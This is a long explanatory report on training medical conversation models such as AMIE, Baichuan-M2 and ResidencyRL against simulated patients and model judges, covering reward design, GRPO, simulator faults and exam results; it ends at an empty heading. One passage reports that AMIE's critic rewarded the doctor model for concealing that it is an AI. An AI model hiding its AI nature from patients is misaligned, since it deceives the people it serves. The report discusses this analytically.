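# Training medical dialogue models on simulated patients, and whether the rewards hold with real ones

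## The medical interview and how a model is trained to conduct one

The medical interview is the conversation in which a clinician finds out why a patient has come, works out what might be wrong and advises what to do next. Much of it is history-taking, in which the clinician asks about the patient's symptoms, earlier illnesses, medicines and circumstances. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that in some settings 60 to 80% of diagnoses come from the history alone.

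Large language models can hold this conversation by text chat, and several groups now train models for it in simulation. The doctor model, the one being trained, questions a simulated patient, which is a second language model given a case description and told to answer as that patient. A judge, usually a third model, then scores the consultation against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Three systems matter most for this report. Tu and colleagues built AMIE, a Google research system whose first version learned from practice consultations in which one model played doctor, patient and critic. *Baichuan-M2* (Baichuan-M2 Team, 2025) describes a medical model of 32 billion parameters, trained with a patient simulator and a generator that writes rubrics to fit each conversation. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) used rewards to train Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on complete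 simulated consultations of up to 60 turns.

### A decision under incomplete information

In one ResidencyRL case, the patient is a 33-year-old woman whose lips began to swell the night before. She suspects an allergy, but the cause is lisinopril, a blood pressure drug she started two weeks earlier. The right advice is to stop taking it and go to an emergency department, where staff can watch her airway. The simulated patient has instructions not to mention the drug unless asked. If the doctor asks about her medicines, she says she takes a blood pressure pill, and she names it only if the doctor then asks which one.

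In a medical interview, the illness is hidden and each answer reveals part of it. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, divide the doctor's task into what to ask, when to stop asking and which action to take. To study it, they built artificial cases in which the score is the value of the final action, fixed for each possible condition of the patient, minus 0.03 for each question. An action worth 0.90 after three questions therefore scores 0.81.

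Under this arithmetic, a question is worth asking only if some answer to it would change the advice. Suppose, with invented figures for the swollen lips, that correct advice is worth 0.9, treating the swelling as an allergy when the pill is to blame is worth 0.2, and the doctor puts the chance of the pill at one in five. Advising for an allergy straight away is then worth 0.76 on average. Asking for the pill's name raises the value to 0.9, a gain of 0.14 against a penalty of 0.03 for asking. If the chance were one in fifty, the gain would shrink to 0.014 and the question would no longer be worth asking. It would be worth asking again if the designer had set the missed case at −1 instead of 0.2, because the gain would then be 0.038. Whether a model learns to ask about a rare emergency can therefore depend on a value the designer chose. Murphy and Saenz say openly that their values are design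 choices and do not estimate real outcomes. Their simulated answers are also always true and always yes or no, which makes it possible to compute the best sequence of questions exactly, something no one can do for a real patient.

### Why exam questions do not teach a model to ask

As an exam vignette, the same case might read: "A 33-year-old woman who started lisinopril two weeks ago has swollen lips but no itching or hives. What is the cause?" A model gets the full reward for naming the drug and none for asking what medicines she takes, which is fair because the vignette already includes that information. Over thousands of such items, training makes the model more likely to answer at once and never rewards it for asking a question. If a patient opens by saying only that her lips are really swollen, a model with this habit will confidently answer about allergies, and the lisinopril never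 comes up.

Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *MediQ*, cut exam vignettes down to the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The models of that time never asked for more unless the prompt offered them the option. Offering the option alone left accuracy 11.3% lower than that of models that had the same limited information and asked nothing. Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *MedRoundsQA*, found that newer models still do worse when they have to ask for information. They gave fifteen models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, the same 1,387 exam cases first as complete records and then as consultations of up to 20 turns. Diagnostic accuracy dropped by 13 to 39 points. Even Baichuan-M2, which had been trained on simulated patients, fell from 48% to 20%. Nearly all the questions were on topic, yet the models collected only 10 to 37% of the fields in the record. Kimi-K2.5 had the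 best consultation score, 42%, but collected just 14% of the fields, so which questions a model asks seems to matter more than how many.

Comparisons between finished models cannot show that the reward is at fault, because the models differ in many other ways. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, come closer to a controlled test, though in mathematics and logic. They started from one version of the model Qwen3-8B and rewarded it only for correct answers to complete problems. Its score on a test of school mathematics rose from 84 to 94. Its score fell from 22.8 to 8.7 on problems with a missing premise, where it earned credit for asking for the premise, answering conditionally or declining to answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise attributes a decline in the ability to handle incomplete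 problems to the training that makes models reason at length. Neither study tested medical history-taking, but training on exam vignettes also rewards correct answers to complete problems.

Hiding part of the vignette only partly removes the incentive to answer without asking questions. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose the right option on 58% of medical exam questions when it had limited information and asked nothing, compared with 86% when it had the full text. A model that never asks questions would therefore still earn a reward for the final answer in more than half of the cases.

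### Patient actors and the OSCE

Medical schools faced a version of this problem long before language models. Students could pass written exams and still be poor at talking to patients, and they had to practise on people who were ill. In 1963 Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, began training people to play patients. According to *Standardized Patients in Medical Education*, a literature review, his students had wanted to practise their skills before using them on live patients. Barrows called these people "programmed patients"; they are now usually called standardised patients or patient actors. *Finding Flourishing in Neurology* recounts that colleagues were hostile at first and doubted that anyone could learn from "fake" patients.

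Examinations changed more slowly. In Britain in the 1970s, a candidate's clinical mark came from one long case and several short ones, so it depended partly on which patients and examiners the candidate got. Examiners also concentrated on the physical examination and largely neglected history-taking. In *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*, Gleeson (2026) gives a first-hand account of how the alternative developed. Ronald Harden and colleagues in Glasgow published a preliminary structured examination in 1975. Gleeson then worked on it with Harden in Dundee, where more than 100 final-year students went through 20 stations in one morning in June 1977 while examiners marked them from checklists. The name OSCE appeared in print in 1979.

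In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates rotate through stations and perform a set task at each, often with an actor playing a patient. *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* reports that OSCEs are used in undergraduate, postgraduate and licensing examinations in virtually every medical discipline. One examiner complained to Gleeson of "intellectual boredom" with the checklists. The United States Medical Licensing Examination dropped its own version, which had 12 encounters of 15 minutes each, after the pandemic.

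Simulated training copies this design closely. A language model replaces the actor, and the judge and its rubric replace the examiner and checklist. The case is still fixed, which also lets a program run the same doctor model through it many times and compare the results.

### From a score to a change in the model

A developer can change how a model conducts a consultation in several ways. Prompting changes only the model's instructions, not the model itself. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good consultations, raising the probability of each word the doctor wrote given the conversation up to that point. This teaches the form of an interview and many sensible questions, but it does not directly train the model to weigh asking another question against deciding now. In reinforcement learning, the model conducts its own consultations, each of which receives a numerical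 score, the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more probable. In mathematics, a program can produce the reward by checking the answer, but a free-flowing consultation has no answer key, so a judge scores it instead.

The first version of AMIE relied on supervised fine-tuning, and its training examples included its own revised practice consultations. Baichuan-M2 and ResidencyRL use reinforcement learning, specifically forms of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The same score may be good on a hard case and poor on an easy one, so earlier methods trained an additional model to predict the expected score. GRPO instead has the doctor model attempt the same case several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average.

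Suppose a judge gives one point for the right cause and one for the right urgency, and the doctor model attempts the swollen-lips case four times.

| Attempt | What the doctor model did | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked the pill's name, identified lisinopril, advised emergency care | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | Identified lisinopril, advised a routine appointment | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Diagnosed an allergy, advised emergency care | 1 | 0 |
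| 4 | Diagnosed an allergy, advised waiting at home | 0 | −1 |

The mean score is (2 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 1. An attempt's advantage is its score minus this mean:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R₁, R₂, R₃, R₄)

Each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Training raises the probability of the model's tokens in attempt 1 and lowers the probability of those in attempt 4, with a limit on how far a single update can go. Attempts 2 and 3 do not push the probabilities either way. The transcript also contains the patient's replies, but Murphy and Saenz exclude them from the update so that the model does not learn to imitate the patient.

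This method gives every question in an attempt the same credit, whether or not it helped. If attempt 1 included a pointless question about dental work, the model is rewarded for it as much as for the question about the pill. If attempt 4 began by asking whether the patient could breathe freely, the model is penalized for that sensible question. Attempts 2 and 3 each got half the case right, and the model learns nothing from either half. Over many cases, useful questions should appear more often in high-scoring attempts and so earn more credit overall. But Murphy and Saenz found that rewarding only the final result often produced models that committed too early or failed on rare, high-risk cases, which is why some methods credit questions individually.

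GRPO also needs the attempts in a group to differ. If four attempts score equally, each has an advantage of zero, and if none of the four asks for the name of the pill, GRPO cannot reinforce that question. Groups are often larger, with 8 attempts per case in Murphy and Saenz's experiments and 64 per problem in *DeepSeekMath*, but a larger group doesn't help if the model never asks the question. Similarly, the Baichuan-M2 Team put supervised fine-tuning first because a model without the basic abilities explores too inefficiently to learn much from reward.

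The original GRPO formula also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which would turn the +1 and −1 of the example into about +1.4 and −1.4. Baichuan-M2 omits this division. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that dividing enlarges the advantages in groups whose scores hardly vary. Scores of 1.1, 1, 1 and 0.9 would also yield about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. When the scores come from a judge, a slight inconsistency in its scoring could therefore affect the model as much as the difference between emergency care and waiting at home.

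### Three behaviours to reward

Rewarding a doctor model for history-taking means rewarding it for gathering the facts that bear on the diagnosis and the advice. The patient expects questions, and the model has several turns to ask them. The typical failure is premature closure, in which the model settles on a diagnosis before asking enough.

A model sometimes has to ask for missing context when the user expects an immediate answer. Someone who types "Which antihistamine is best for swollen lips?" expects the name of a product, but the answer depends on whether they take the blood pressure pill. The model has to notice that this is missing, then decide whether to ask before answering or to give one recommendation for people who take such a drug and another for everyone else. A user who wanted a one-line answer may leave after the first question, whereas a patient in a consultation will put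 up with a dozen. A model can therefore be thorough in consultations and still answer the antihistamine question with a brand name, because rewarding thorough interviews does not necessarily teach it to ask for missing context when a user wants a quick answer.

Safe escalation means advising more urgent or in-person care when the conversation reveals a red flag, a symptom or fact that suggests a dangerous condition. The two possible errors are under-triage, where the advice is less urgent than the case needs, and over-triage, where it is more urgent. A reward has to penalize both, because if it penalized only under-triage, a model could avoid every penalty by sending everyone to hospital.

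Escalation is easy to confuse with a model's declining to decide. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested three models on 50 synthetic cases at four stages of disclosure. The models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. The three models did not all make the same choice in 137 of the 200 situations. With every fact disclosed, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more in half of them, although nothing remained to ask. Handing over a case in this test sets no deadline. Escalation has to set one, because advising the woman with the swollen lips to see a doctor next week would be under-triage.

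## AMIE: self-play with a simulated patient and a critic

Google built the first version of AMIE on PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model. It first fine-tuned the model on exam questions, summaries of medical notes and transcripts of real clinic visits. The 98,919 visits, all in the United States, covered only 168 conditions and reasons for visiting. The transcripts were also hard to learn from because they contained interruptions, slang and remarks that only the people in the room could follow. Tu and colleagues therefore had AMIE practise on invented cases, in a procedure they call self-play because the same model takes every part. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the 2024 preprint, describes the same training and reports a larger test.

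### From a diagnosis to a consultation

Each practice case started from the name of a disease. A search engine returned 60 passages about it, 20 each on who gets the disease, its symptoms and how doctors manage it. PaLM 2 discarded the irrelevant passages, and AMIE wrote patient vignettes to fit the rest. A vignette contained the patient's background, symptoms, medical history and questions for the doctor, along with the diagnosis and a management plan. In every iteration, AMIE generated 11,686 dialogues covering 5,230 conditions, with four for each of the 613 common conditions and two for each of the 4,617 rarer ones.

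Three copies of AMIE took part in each conversation. One played the doctor, who had no information about the patient in advance and was told to ask at most two questions at a time. Another played the patient, who had the vignette and was told to answer honestly and ask any questions that came up. The third, the moderator, ended the conversation when someone said goodbye, or when the doctor had given a diagnosis and treatment plan and the patient had no more questions. The dialogues averaged about 21 turns, compared with 150 in the real visits.

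### The critic and the two loops

A fourth copy of AMIE, the critic, then read the conversation. Unlike the doctor, it had the vignette and the true diagnosis. It gave written feedback on four criteria.

| What the critic checks | What a revision can teach |
|---|---|
| The doctor is empathetic, professional and concise, and deals with the patient's latest question or comment | To respond to the patient before continuing the interview |
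| The doctor asks one or two questions at a time and does not repeat them | To keep track of what the patient has already said |
| The doctor does not reveal that it is an AI chatbot, stays accurate and keeps the conversation flowing | To sound like a human clinician |
| The doctor asks enough to identify at least two likely diagnoses, narrows them down towards the true one and offers treatment | To take a history that separates one disease from another |

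The third criterion suited a blinded exam, in which neither AMIE nor the physicians could reveal who they were. A service for patients would need to teach the model to disclose that it is an AI. None of the four criteria directs the critic to check whether the advice was urgent enough, although it could still object to a routine appointment for the woman with swollen lips under the fourth criterion, which covers treatment.

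After the critic gave its comments, the AI doctor restarted the conversation with the same patient, using those comments and the earlier conversation as context. AMIE went through this inner loop twice for each case. In the outer loop, the researchers fine-tuned AMIE on the revised dialogues, and the new version played all the parts in the next iteration.

The supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* includes one round of self-play for a 55-year-old data entry clerk with carpal tunnel syndrome, a compressed nerve in the wrist. In the first conversation, the doctor asks whether she has noticed any weakness in her hand, and she says she has trouble gripping things. The critic recommends asking more specifically which fingers are weak. In the second conversation, the doctor asks which fingers are weak straight after her opening message, which mentions numbness,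 tingling and pain but not weakness. The question makes sense only if the doctor remembers the first conversation. If a dialogue like this goes into the training set, AMIE may learn to assume a symptom it should have asked about.

The critic also missed a problem in the first conversation. The doctor recommended a splint and painkillers, with an in-person visit only if the symptoms persisted or got worse. According to the supplement, the main recommendation should have been for a physician to examine the patient, to judge the severity and rule out more worrying causes.

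### Learning from examples instead of a score

For fine-tuning, the researchers picked about three of the doctor's messages from each dialogue. AMIE learned to predict each one from the conversation before it. They did the same with the patient's messages, so AMIE also trained to play the patient. For the doctor's part, training reduces this quantity:

L = − Σ_d k_d Σ_t log P(message t of dialogue d | conversation before t)

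Here k_d is 1 if dialogue d stays in the training set and 0 otherwise. An automatic check compared AMIE's list of possible diagnoses with the diagnosis in the vignette and removed dialogues where the list left it out. Tu and colleagues call this check a "proxy reward signal", but it only filters the dialogues AMIE learns to imitate, and training does not maximize a numerical reward.

If a dialogue in the swollen-lips case diagnosed an allergy and advised waiting at home, the diagnosis check would remove it. AMIE would then learn nothing from the mistake, whereas GRPO would make those messages less probable. A dialogue that identified lisinopril as the cause but advised a routine appointment would pass the check. Unless the critic or another filter caught the error, AMIE would learn to imitate the bad advice along with the good questions.

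Written criticism also has an advantage over a score, because a critic that knows the diagnosis can suggest questions the model never asked, whereas GRPO can only reinforce questions that appear in at least one attempt. The drawback is that a doctor who doesn't know the diagnosis has to ask some questions about diseases the patient turns out not to have, and a critic that steers the conversation towards the true diagnosis may treat those questions as unnecessary.

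### An honest patient

A simulated patient instructed to answer honestly can still volunteer too much. In the carpal tunnel example, the patient's first message includes their age, sex and almost every symptom in the vignette, so the dialogue gives AMIE little practice in drawing out facts that a patient hasn't thought to mention. Some later simulators, including ResidencyRL's, specify which facts the patient should hold back.

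The instruction also does not specify how the patient should answer questions about details the vignette leaves out. This vignette mentions high blood pressure and an underactive thyroid but no medicines or weakness, yet the patient reports a weak grip and says she takes levothyroxine and lisinopril. In the second conversation, she adds a multivitamin and fish oil. These invented details fit the diagnosis, but an invented symptom that suggested a different disease could make a well-reasoned consultation fail the diagnosis check.

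The researchers also tested AMIE on less cooperative simulated patients. They gave the patient seven personalities and ran each through the 159 scenarios of their exam. Diagnostic accuracy held up with worriers and with chatty patients who went off topic. It fell moderately with patients who were rude, easily offended or exaggerating their symptoms to get a complete check-up, and it fell most with patients who spoke poor English. The exaggerator comes closest to testing the honesty assumption, but the researchers didn't instruct any of the seven to withhold a relevant fact until the doctor asked for it.

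### One model in every part

Peter Szolovits, a referee for *Nature*, wrote that he had expected a system relying on itself this way to "go off the rails" and get worse. Tu and colleagues replied by pointing to the diagnosis check. Every vignette has a known diagnosis, so a dialogue cannot pass merely because all the copies of AMIE agree. The web passages also add some knowledge from outside the model.

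These safeguards protect the diagnosis better than the rest of the consultation. If AMIE wrongly treats a warning sign as harmless, it may not ask about that sign when playing the doctor, or notice the omission when acting as the critic. The critic also had to judge which other diagnoses were plausible, since each vignette listed only one. Because AMIE is trained to play the patient too, the simulated patient may come to answer in ways that suit AMIE's style of questioning. No experiment in the paper measures this effect.

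### Whether revision improved the dialogues

To test the inner loop, the researchers had AMIE itself rate 1,142 dialogues on common conditions before and after one round of criticism. It used four measures from PACES, a British clinical exam for physicians, and on average rated the revised dialogues higher on all four. The researchers had checked AMIE's ratings against specialists' ratings of 159 pairs of real exam consultations. AMIE predicted the specialists' median ranking about as well as an individual specialist did.

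All four measures came from the parts of the exam on handling patients' concerns and looking after their welfare, so they provide little evidence about whether revision made the history more complete or the diagnosis more accurate. The same model also wrote and judged the revisions, and its agreement with specialists on consultations with patient actors may not extend to AMIE's own simulated dialogues.

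Tu and colleagues also compared dialogues rather than models. They report no results for a version of AMIE trained without self-play, so we cannot tell from their results how much the simulated dialogues contributed to its performance.

### The exam with patient actors

The main test, an OSCE conducted by text chat, compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians, half in Canada and half in India, who had a median of seven years' experience after residency. Patient actors played 159 scenarios. In each, the actor chatted for up to 20 minutes with AMIE and, separately, with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. Three specialists then rated both consultations, also without knowing which was AMIE's.

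AMIE's list of possible diagnoses contained the right one more often than the physicians' lists did, whether counting only the first entry or the first ten. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the patient actors did so on 25 of 26. The specialists found no significant difference in avoiding made-up facts or giving appropriate escalation advice. In the preprint's smaller analysis, with 149 scenarios and one specialist per consultation, AMIE was ahead on 28 of the 32 specialist measures and 24 of the 26 patient-actor measures.

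AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the physicians because it was better at interpreting information, though only about as good at gathering useful facts. When the researchers gave it transcripts of the physicians' consultations, its diagnoses were about as accurate as those from its own consultations, and in both cases more accurate than the physicians'. Specialists rated AMIE's history-taking more highly, but it did not produce more useful information for the diagnosis.

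The scenarios may not have demanded much skill in questioning. AMIE could usually produce an accurate list of possible diagnoses from the first ten turns of a conversation, no matter who had conducted it. According to the supplement, patient actors may describe symptoms more clearly and clinically than real patients do.

It also prints the physician's and AMIE's consultations for one scenario, in which a 45-year-old smoker had chest pain two hours earlier. The physician asked about nausea, palpitations and faintness, then told her to go to an emergency room if the pain came back. AMIE asked fewer questions but told her to get an in-person evaluation immediately. A more thorough history does not always lead to safer advice. Across all the scenarios, however, AMIE was not significantly better at escalation.

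The journal version has ten more scenarios because a second referee objected that the researchers had designed and tested AMIE as if every patient were ill. The referee argued that in primary care, most of the work on new symptoms is ruling disease out. The researchers added ten cases with no new worrying diagnosis, such as constipation that had already resolved. AMIE again did better, but with only ten cases the difference was not significant. Self-play has the same bias, since every vignette begins with a medical condition and the doctor is supposed to finish with a diagnosis and treatment plan.

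Text chat also favoured AMIE. Physicians rarely consult by live chat, and those in the study had only two pilot sessions, whereas AMIE had trained on thousands of simulated chats. AMIE's messages were longer and more structured, which may have made it seem more attentive and revealed which consultations were its own.

Before each reply, AMIE followed prompts to summarize the case, list possible diagnoses and missing information, and assess the urgency. It then drafted a message and revised it. The exam therefore tested the trained model together with this procedure. The procedure explicitly covered urgency, which the critic's criteria did not mention.

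### Care over several visits

In 2026 *Nature* published a study of AMIE in follow-up care, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*. Its supplement lists 21 primary care physicians, 11 in Canada and 10 in India, and 100 scenarios of three visits each. Each of the 50 conditions had two scenarios, one of them harder because the patient gave inconsistent information, had several illnesses, or both. Actors again played the patients, but a separate study tried AMIE with people who had urgent care appointments.

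One part of this version of AMIE talked to the patient, while the other searched 627 clinical guideline documents, drafted four management plans and merged them into one. The physicians had access to the same guidelines. According to Nature Asia (2026), AMIE matched them in management reasoning overall, chose more precise tests and treatments, and followed the guidelines more closely. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu et al., 2025), the preprint of the study, also compared AMIE with physicians on questions about medicines. Both did better when they could look up drug information, and AMIE outperformed the physicians on the harder questions.

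The training had changed considerably since the first version. The base model was now Gemini 1.5 Flash, and a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote or rewrote the practice dialogues. For the multi-visit cases, the larger model outlined each visit and then wrote both sides of the conversation in a single pass, so no separate simulated doctor had to get information by questioning a simulated patient. It then criticized and revised each draft, and an automated filter removed dialogues with faults such as made-up facts or a premature diagnosis.

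Reinforcement learning followed, using single replies rather than complete consultations. The researchers first trained a reward model to predict how highly a rater would score a response, using pairs of responses that clinical experts or Gemini 1.5 Pro had compared. AMIE then wrote one reply to each of 13,104 partial dialogues, and training increased the probability of replies that the reward model scored highly. Each dialogue ended with that reply, so a question could be rewarded for how a rater would judge it but not for the answer it drew from the patient.

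The researchers measured the effect of this training by rerunning the exam in simulation. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the patients and judged the 300 visits. The table shows the percentage of visits it rated favourably when each model ran inside the full system.

| Measure | Gemini 1.5 Flash | The same model after AMIE's training | Gemini 2.5 Flash, without AMIE's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a family history | 84.7 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
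| Taking a medication history | 96.7 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| Appropriate escalation | 94.0 | 89.7 | 98.3 |
| Appropriate management plan | 79.0 | 72.3 | 93.7 |

Training improved history-taking but made escalation and management worse. The drop in escalation amounts to only about 13 visits, but escalation and management scores also fell in the three simpler set-ups the researchers tried. The researchers suggest that training may have weakened the model's general ability to follow instructions. The reward may also have contributed, since it was based on single replies and not on whether the whole consultation ended with advice of the right urgency.

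Prompting alone could produce much of the gain in history-taking. With a basic prompt, the original Gemini 1.5 Flash took an adequate family history in 64.3% of visits. AMIE's training raised this to 82.0%, while step-by-step reasoning instructions raised it to 82.7% without training. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on almost every measure, but its scores may be inflated because the same model also played the patient and judged the result. For the exam with patient actors, the researchers kept the trained Gemini 1.5 Flash despite its weaker escalation and management because they considered conversation quality crucial.

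## How a simulated patient is built and what it discloses

AMIE's first simulated patients had only a vignette and an instruction to answer honestly, and they could volunteer too much. Later developers control the patient more closely. A case record fixes what is true about the patient, a personality shapes how the patient talks, and disclosure rules set what the patient volunteers and what they reveal only when asked. The simulation also needs a way to end the conversation. All of these affect which questions increase the doctor model's reward during training.

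### The case record

A case can come from a real patient or from a model. *Baichuan-M2* describes a simulator whose cases come from de-identified clinical records across several specialties, so the mix of diseases resembles that in clinics. But clinicians write these records and include terms and findings that the patient may never have known. The simulator for psychiatric interviews in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) is therefore meant to keep simulated patients from presenting clinician-only information as their own knowledge.

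Records are also incomplete. Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *PatientSim*, built 170 patient profiles from emergency department records, each with 24 items, but doctors soon ask about something outside those items. Earlier simulators had the patient say "I don't know" or report a normal result. Kyung and colleagues argue that the first response restricts the doctor's questions and the second can mislead, so they let the model fill the gaps. With Llama 3.3 70B as the patient, about 39% of the informative sentences contained at least one detail missing from the profile. Clinicians rated such sentences 3.91 out of 4 for plausibility. As with AMIE's patients, though, a plausible invented detail can still point to the wrong disease, so that a well-reasoned consultation goes unrewarded.

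*VeriSim* (2026) warns that a PatientSim patient told to have a poor memory might invent a timeline that contradicts the record. Kyung and colleagues found contradictions in about 2% of the sentences they could check against the patient's profile. *VeriSim* also objects that the records come mainly from intensive care patients, many of whom could not speak, but this is a weaker objection because PatientSim's cases are emergency department visits.

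Liévin and colleagues had a model write the cases for ResidencyRL. Their program first samples a patient's age, ethnicity, first name and city from US statistics, then picks one of 81 presenting complaints. Gemini 3.1 Pro then writes the history, the medicines, the true diagnosis and a ranked list of alternatives. The symptoms the patient has and lacks come from DDXPlus, a dataset that links diseases to findings. A complexity setting ranges from textbook cases to patients who give unreliable histories and have rare diseases that mimic harmless ones. A model then checks each case and accepts, corrects or rejects it, and a program removes near-duplicates.

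This process produced 49,870 ordinary cases, 5,000 with a planted fact that the doctor has to uncover, and 2,583 with a difficult or deceptive patient. These groups made up 83%, 15% and 2% of the training mix, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes and checks the cases and later judges the consultations, so all three steps may share the same blind spots, a risk also present in AMIE's self-play.

### Personality and the facts it can distort

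Each ResidencyRL patient has scores on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. Patients high in neuroticism amplify their symptoms, and those low in agreeableness challenge the doctor. An effort score from 1 to 5 sets how much the patient writes. The woman with the swollen lips scores 100 for agreeableness, 25 for extraversion and 2 for effort, so she is polite and says very little. Health literacy affects vocabulary, so a patient who knows little about medicine might say "the little white heart pill" instead of "atenolol 50 mg".

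The Baichuan-M2 simulator gives its patients a social background and a personality type modelled on the 16 Myers-Briggs types. Extroverted patients ask about treatments, introverted ones accept what they hear, and those short of money often resist expensive options.

Adding a personality can make the simulated patient less reliable. The Baichuan-M2 Team tested this with DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model they only prompted to play patients. A fact score measured how well its replies kept to the patient's record without inventing anything. A privacy score measured how often it avoided revealing personal details unrelated to the doctor's question. When the team added personality and social background to the prompt, the patients were truer to character, but both scores fell significantly. One likely reason is that a talkative or anxious character gives the model more chances to add details.

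Larger models stayed in character better but cost too much to run throughout training. Smaller ones behaved inconsistently, which made it harder for the doctor model's training to converge. The team identified three faults and divided the simulator into parts to prevent them.

| Fault | Possible effect on training, in the swollen-lips case | Part that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking facts | The patient mentions lisinopril unasked, so attempts that never asked about medicines score as well as those that did | Factual unit |
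| Contradicting the record | The patient says she takes no medicines, so the right question earns nothing | Factual unit |
| Ending wrongly | The conversation stops before the doctor asks about medicines, or carries on after the advice | Termination gate |

The affective unit, a model trained on synthetic data, writes replies that suit the patient's character. The factual unit checks them against the record during the conversation. The termination gate ends the conversation when it detects a preset trigger, such as the doctor giving a diagnosis. According to *Baichuan-M2*, this arrangement improved the personality score, kept the other two scores stable, and let a smaller model perform about as well as a large one. All three scores measure how well the simulated patient follows the script, so a simulator could do well on them and still behave unlike real patients.

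*Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026) reports that patients who took the initiative disrupted consultations and made them hard to reproduce, so the developers gave up some of the previous version's variety and switched to a passive patient. In 75% of training conversations, the doctor starts from nothing and has to draw out the history. In the other 25%, the doctor first sees a prewritten piece of dialogue that ends with a question from the patient, often an anxious one about how serious the illness is. The simulator doesn't see this dialogue, because it might copy the style and stop being passive. The doctor practises handling an interruption, but the simulated patient that replies next has no record of it. The developers chose this design to keep training stable, so it is little evidence of how often real patients take the initiative.

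How a conversation ends also affects what the doctor can learn. With Baichuan-M2's gate, a doctor model that names a diagnosis too early may be unable to ask more questions. In ResidencyRL, the doctor ends the consultation unless the turn limit is reached first. Liévin and colleagues describe no rule that lets the patient get fed up and leave. A doctor model trained on patients who don't leave early has less reason to ask its most important question first.

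### What comes out, and when

ResidencyRL's patients volunteer their main complaint and their worries. They give background information, such as earlier illnesses and details of medicines, only when asked about it directly. Cases with a planted fact add a third, stricter rule.

| Kind of fact | What makes the patient reveal it | In the swollen-lips case |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint and worries | Nothing; the patient volunteers them | Her lips are swollen |
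| Background | A direct question on the topic | She takes a blood pressure pill, and penicillin gives her a rash |
| Planted fact | A question that asks for exactly that fact | The pill is lisinopril, which she started two weeks ago |

Planted facts fall into four groups: social circumstances and lifestyle, details of medicines, exact features of a symptom, and exposures such as travel. For each fact, the case specifies the question the doctor has to ask and the likely diagnoses with and without the answer. For example, a headache could be mistaken for a migraine if the doctor doesn't learn that it came on like a thunderclap, which suggests bleeding around the brain.

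To control the pace, patients also keep replies under about 50 words and raise their concerns one at a time. If the doctor asks several questions in one message, the patient answers only the first. Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the patient and was also the starting point for training the doctor. Before sending a reply, the patient model checks a draft for eleven kinds of failure, including being too cooperative and showing more knowledge than the patient plausibly would have. It has no access to the scoring rubric or the doctor's private reasoning.

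### The swollen-lips case

This patient is also instructed to reveal the planted fact only if the doctor asks about the exact name or class of the drug, not in response to general questions such as whether there is anything else the doctor should know.

In the training conversation that Liévin and colleagues print, the doctor first asks the patient about breathing, swallowing, the timing of the swelling and any rash, then about her medicines. When she mentions the blood pressure pill, the doctor asks for its exact name and how long she has been taking it, and she answers both questions.

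By the first-question rule, she should have given only the name. She had also answered both halves of earlier double questions. Later she follows the rule, and some questions go unanswered. When the doctor asks about allergies and about unexplained swelling in her family, she mentions only penicillin. The doctor doesn't ask about her family again, and hereditary angioedema, an inherited cause of swelling, stays on its list of possibilities. When it asks whether she smokes, drinks or uses drugs, she replies "No, nothing else", although she drinks at weekends according to her record. She may have been answering the second half of the previous message, about other chronic conditions. The eleven checks did not catch any of this.

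The trained doctor model did not fully learn to ask one question at a time. Oncologists who reviewed 100 of its simulated cancer consultations noted that it repeatedly asked several questions in one turn, which they thought could overwhelm a patient. The simulated patient may have contributed to this, because it sometimes answered both when asked two questions together. If it had reliably answered only the first, the model would have lost information by asking several at once and might have learned to stop.

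At the end of the conversation, the doctor model tells the patient that a provider will be with her shortly, and she thanks it. The diagnosis, the need for emergency care and the instruction to stop lisinopril go into forms for a clinician, so the simulated patient never has to understand the advice or decide whether to follow it.

### Patients who mislead

In the adversarial cases, the patient has extra instructions to be difficult in a particular way. The nine categories include concealed emergencies, signs of abuse, mental health crises and attempts to manipulate the doctor. In a concealed emergency, the patient plays down the symptoms, blames them on something harmless and resists going to hospital.

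The simulated patient has three levels of resistance to questioning. At level 1, the patient drops the deception after one direct question. At level 3, the patient keeps it up over several turns and deflects direct questions, so the doctor has to persist with empathy to get the critical details. The instructions stay the same throughout a conversation, which makes the test repeatable.

According to *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), simulated patients are usually cooperative and truthful, and their honesty does not vary by topic. A real patient, however, may be honest about chest pain but lie about using cocaine.

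Language models may also be poor at playing unpleasant people. Kyung and colleagues compared eight models in 37 personas. One was a highly confused patient, and the others combined six personalities with different levels of English and memory. Most models had trouble portraying impatience and distrust. Kyung and colleagues suspect this is because safety training discourages models from being rude. If so, a simulated patient labeled as distrustful can still be fairly easy to talk to.

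### Habits that fit the simulator

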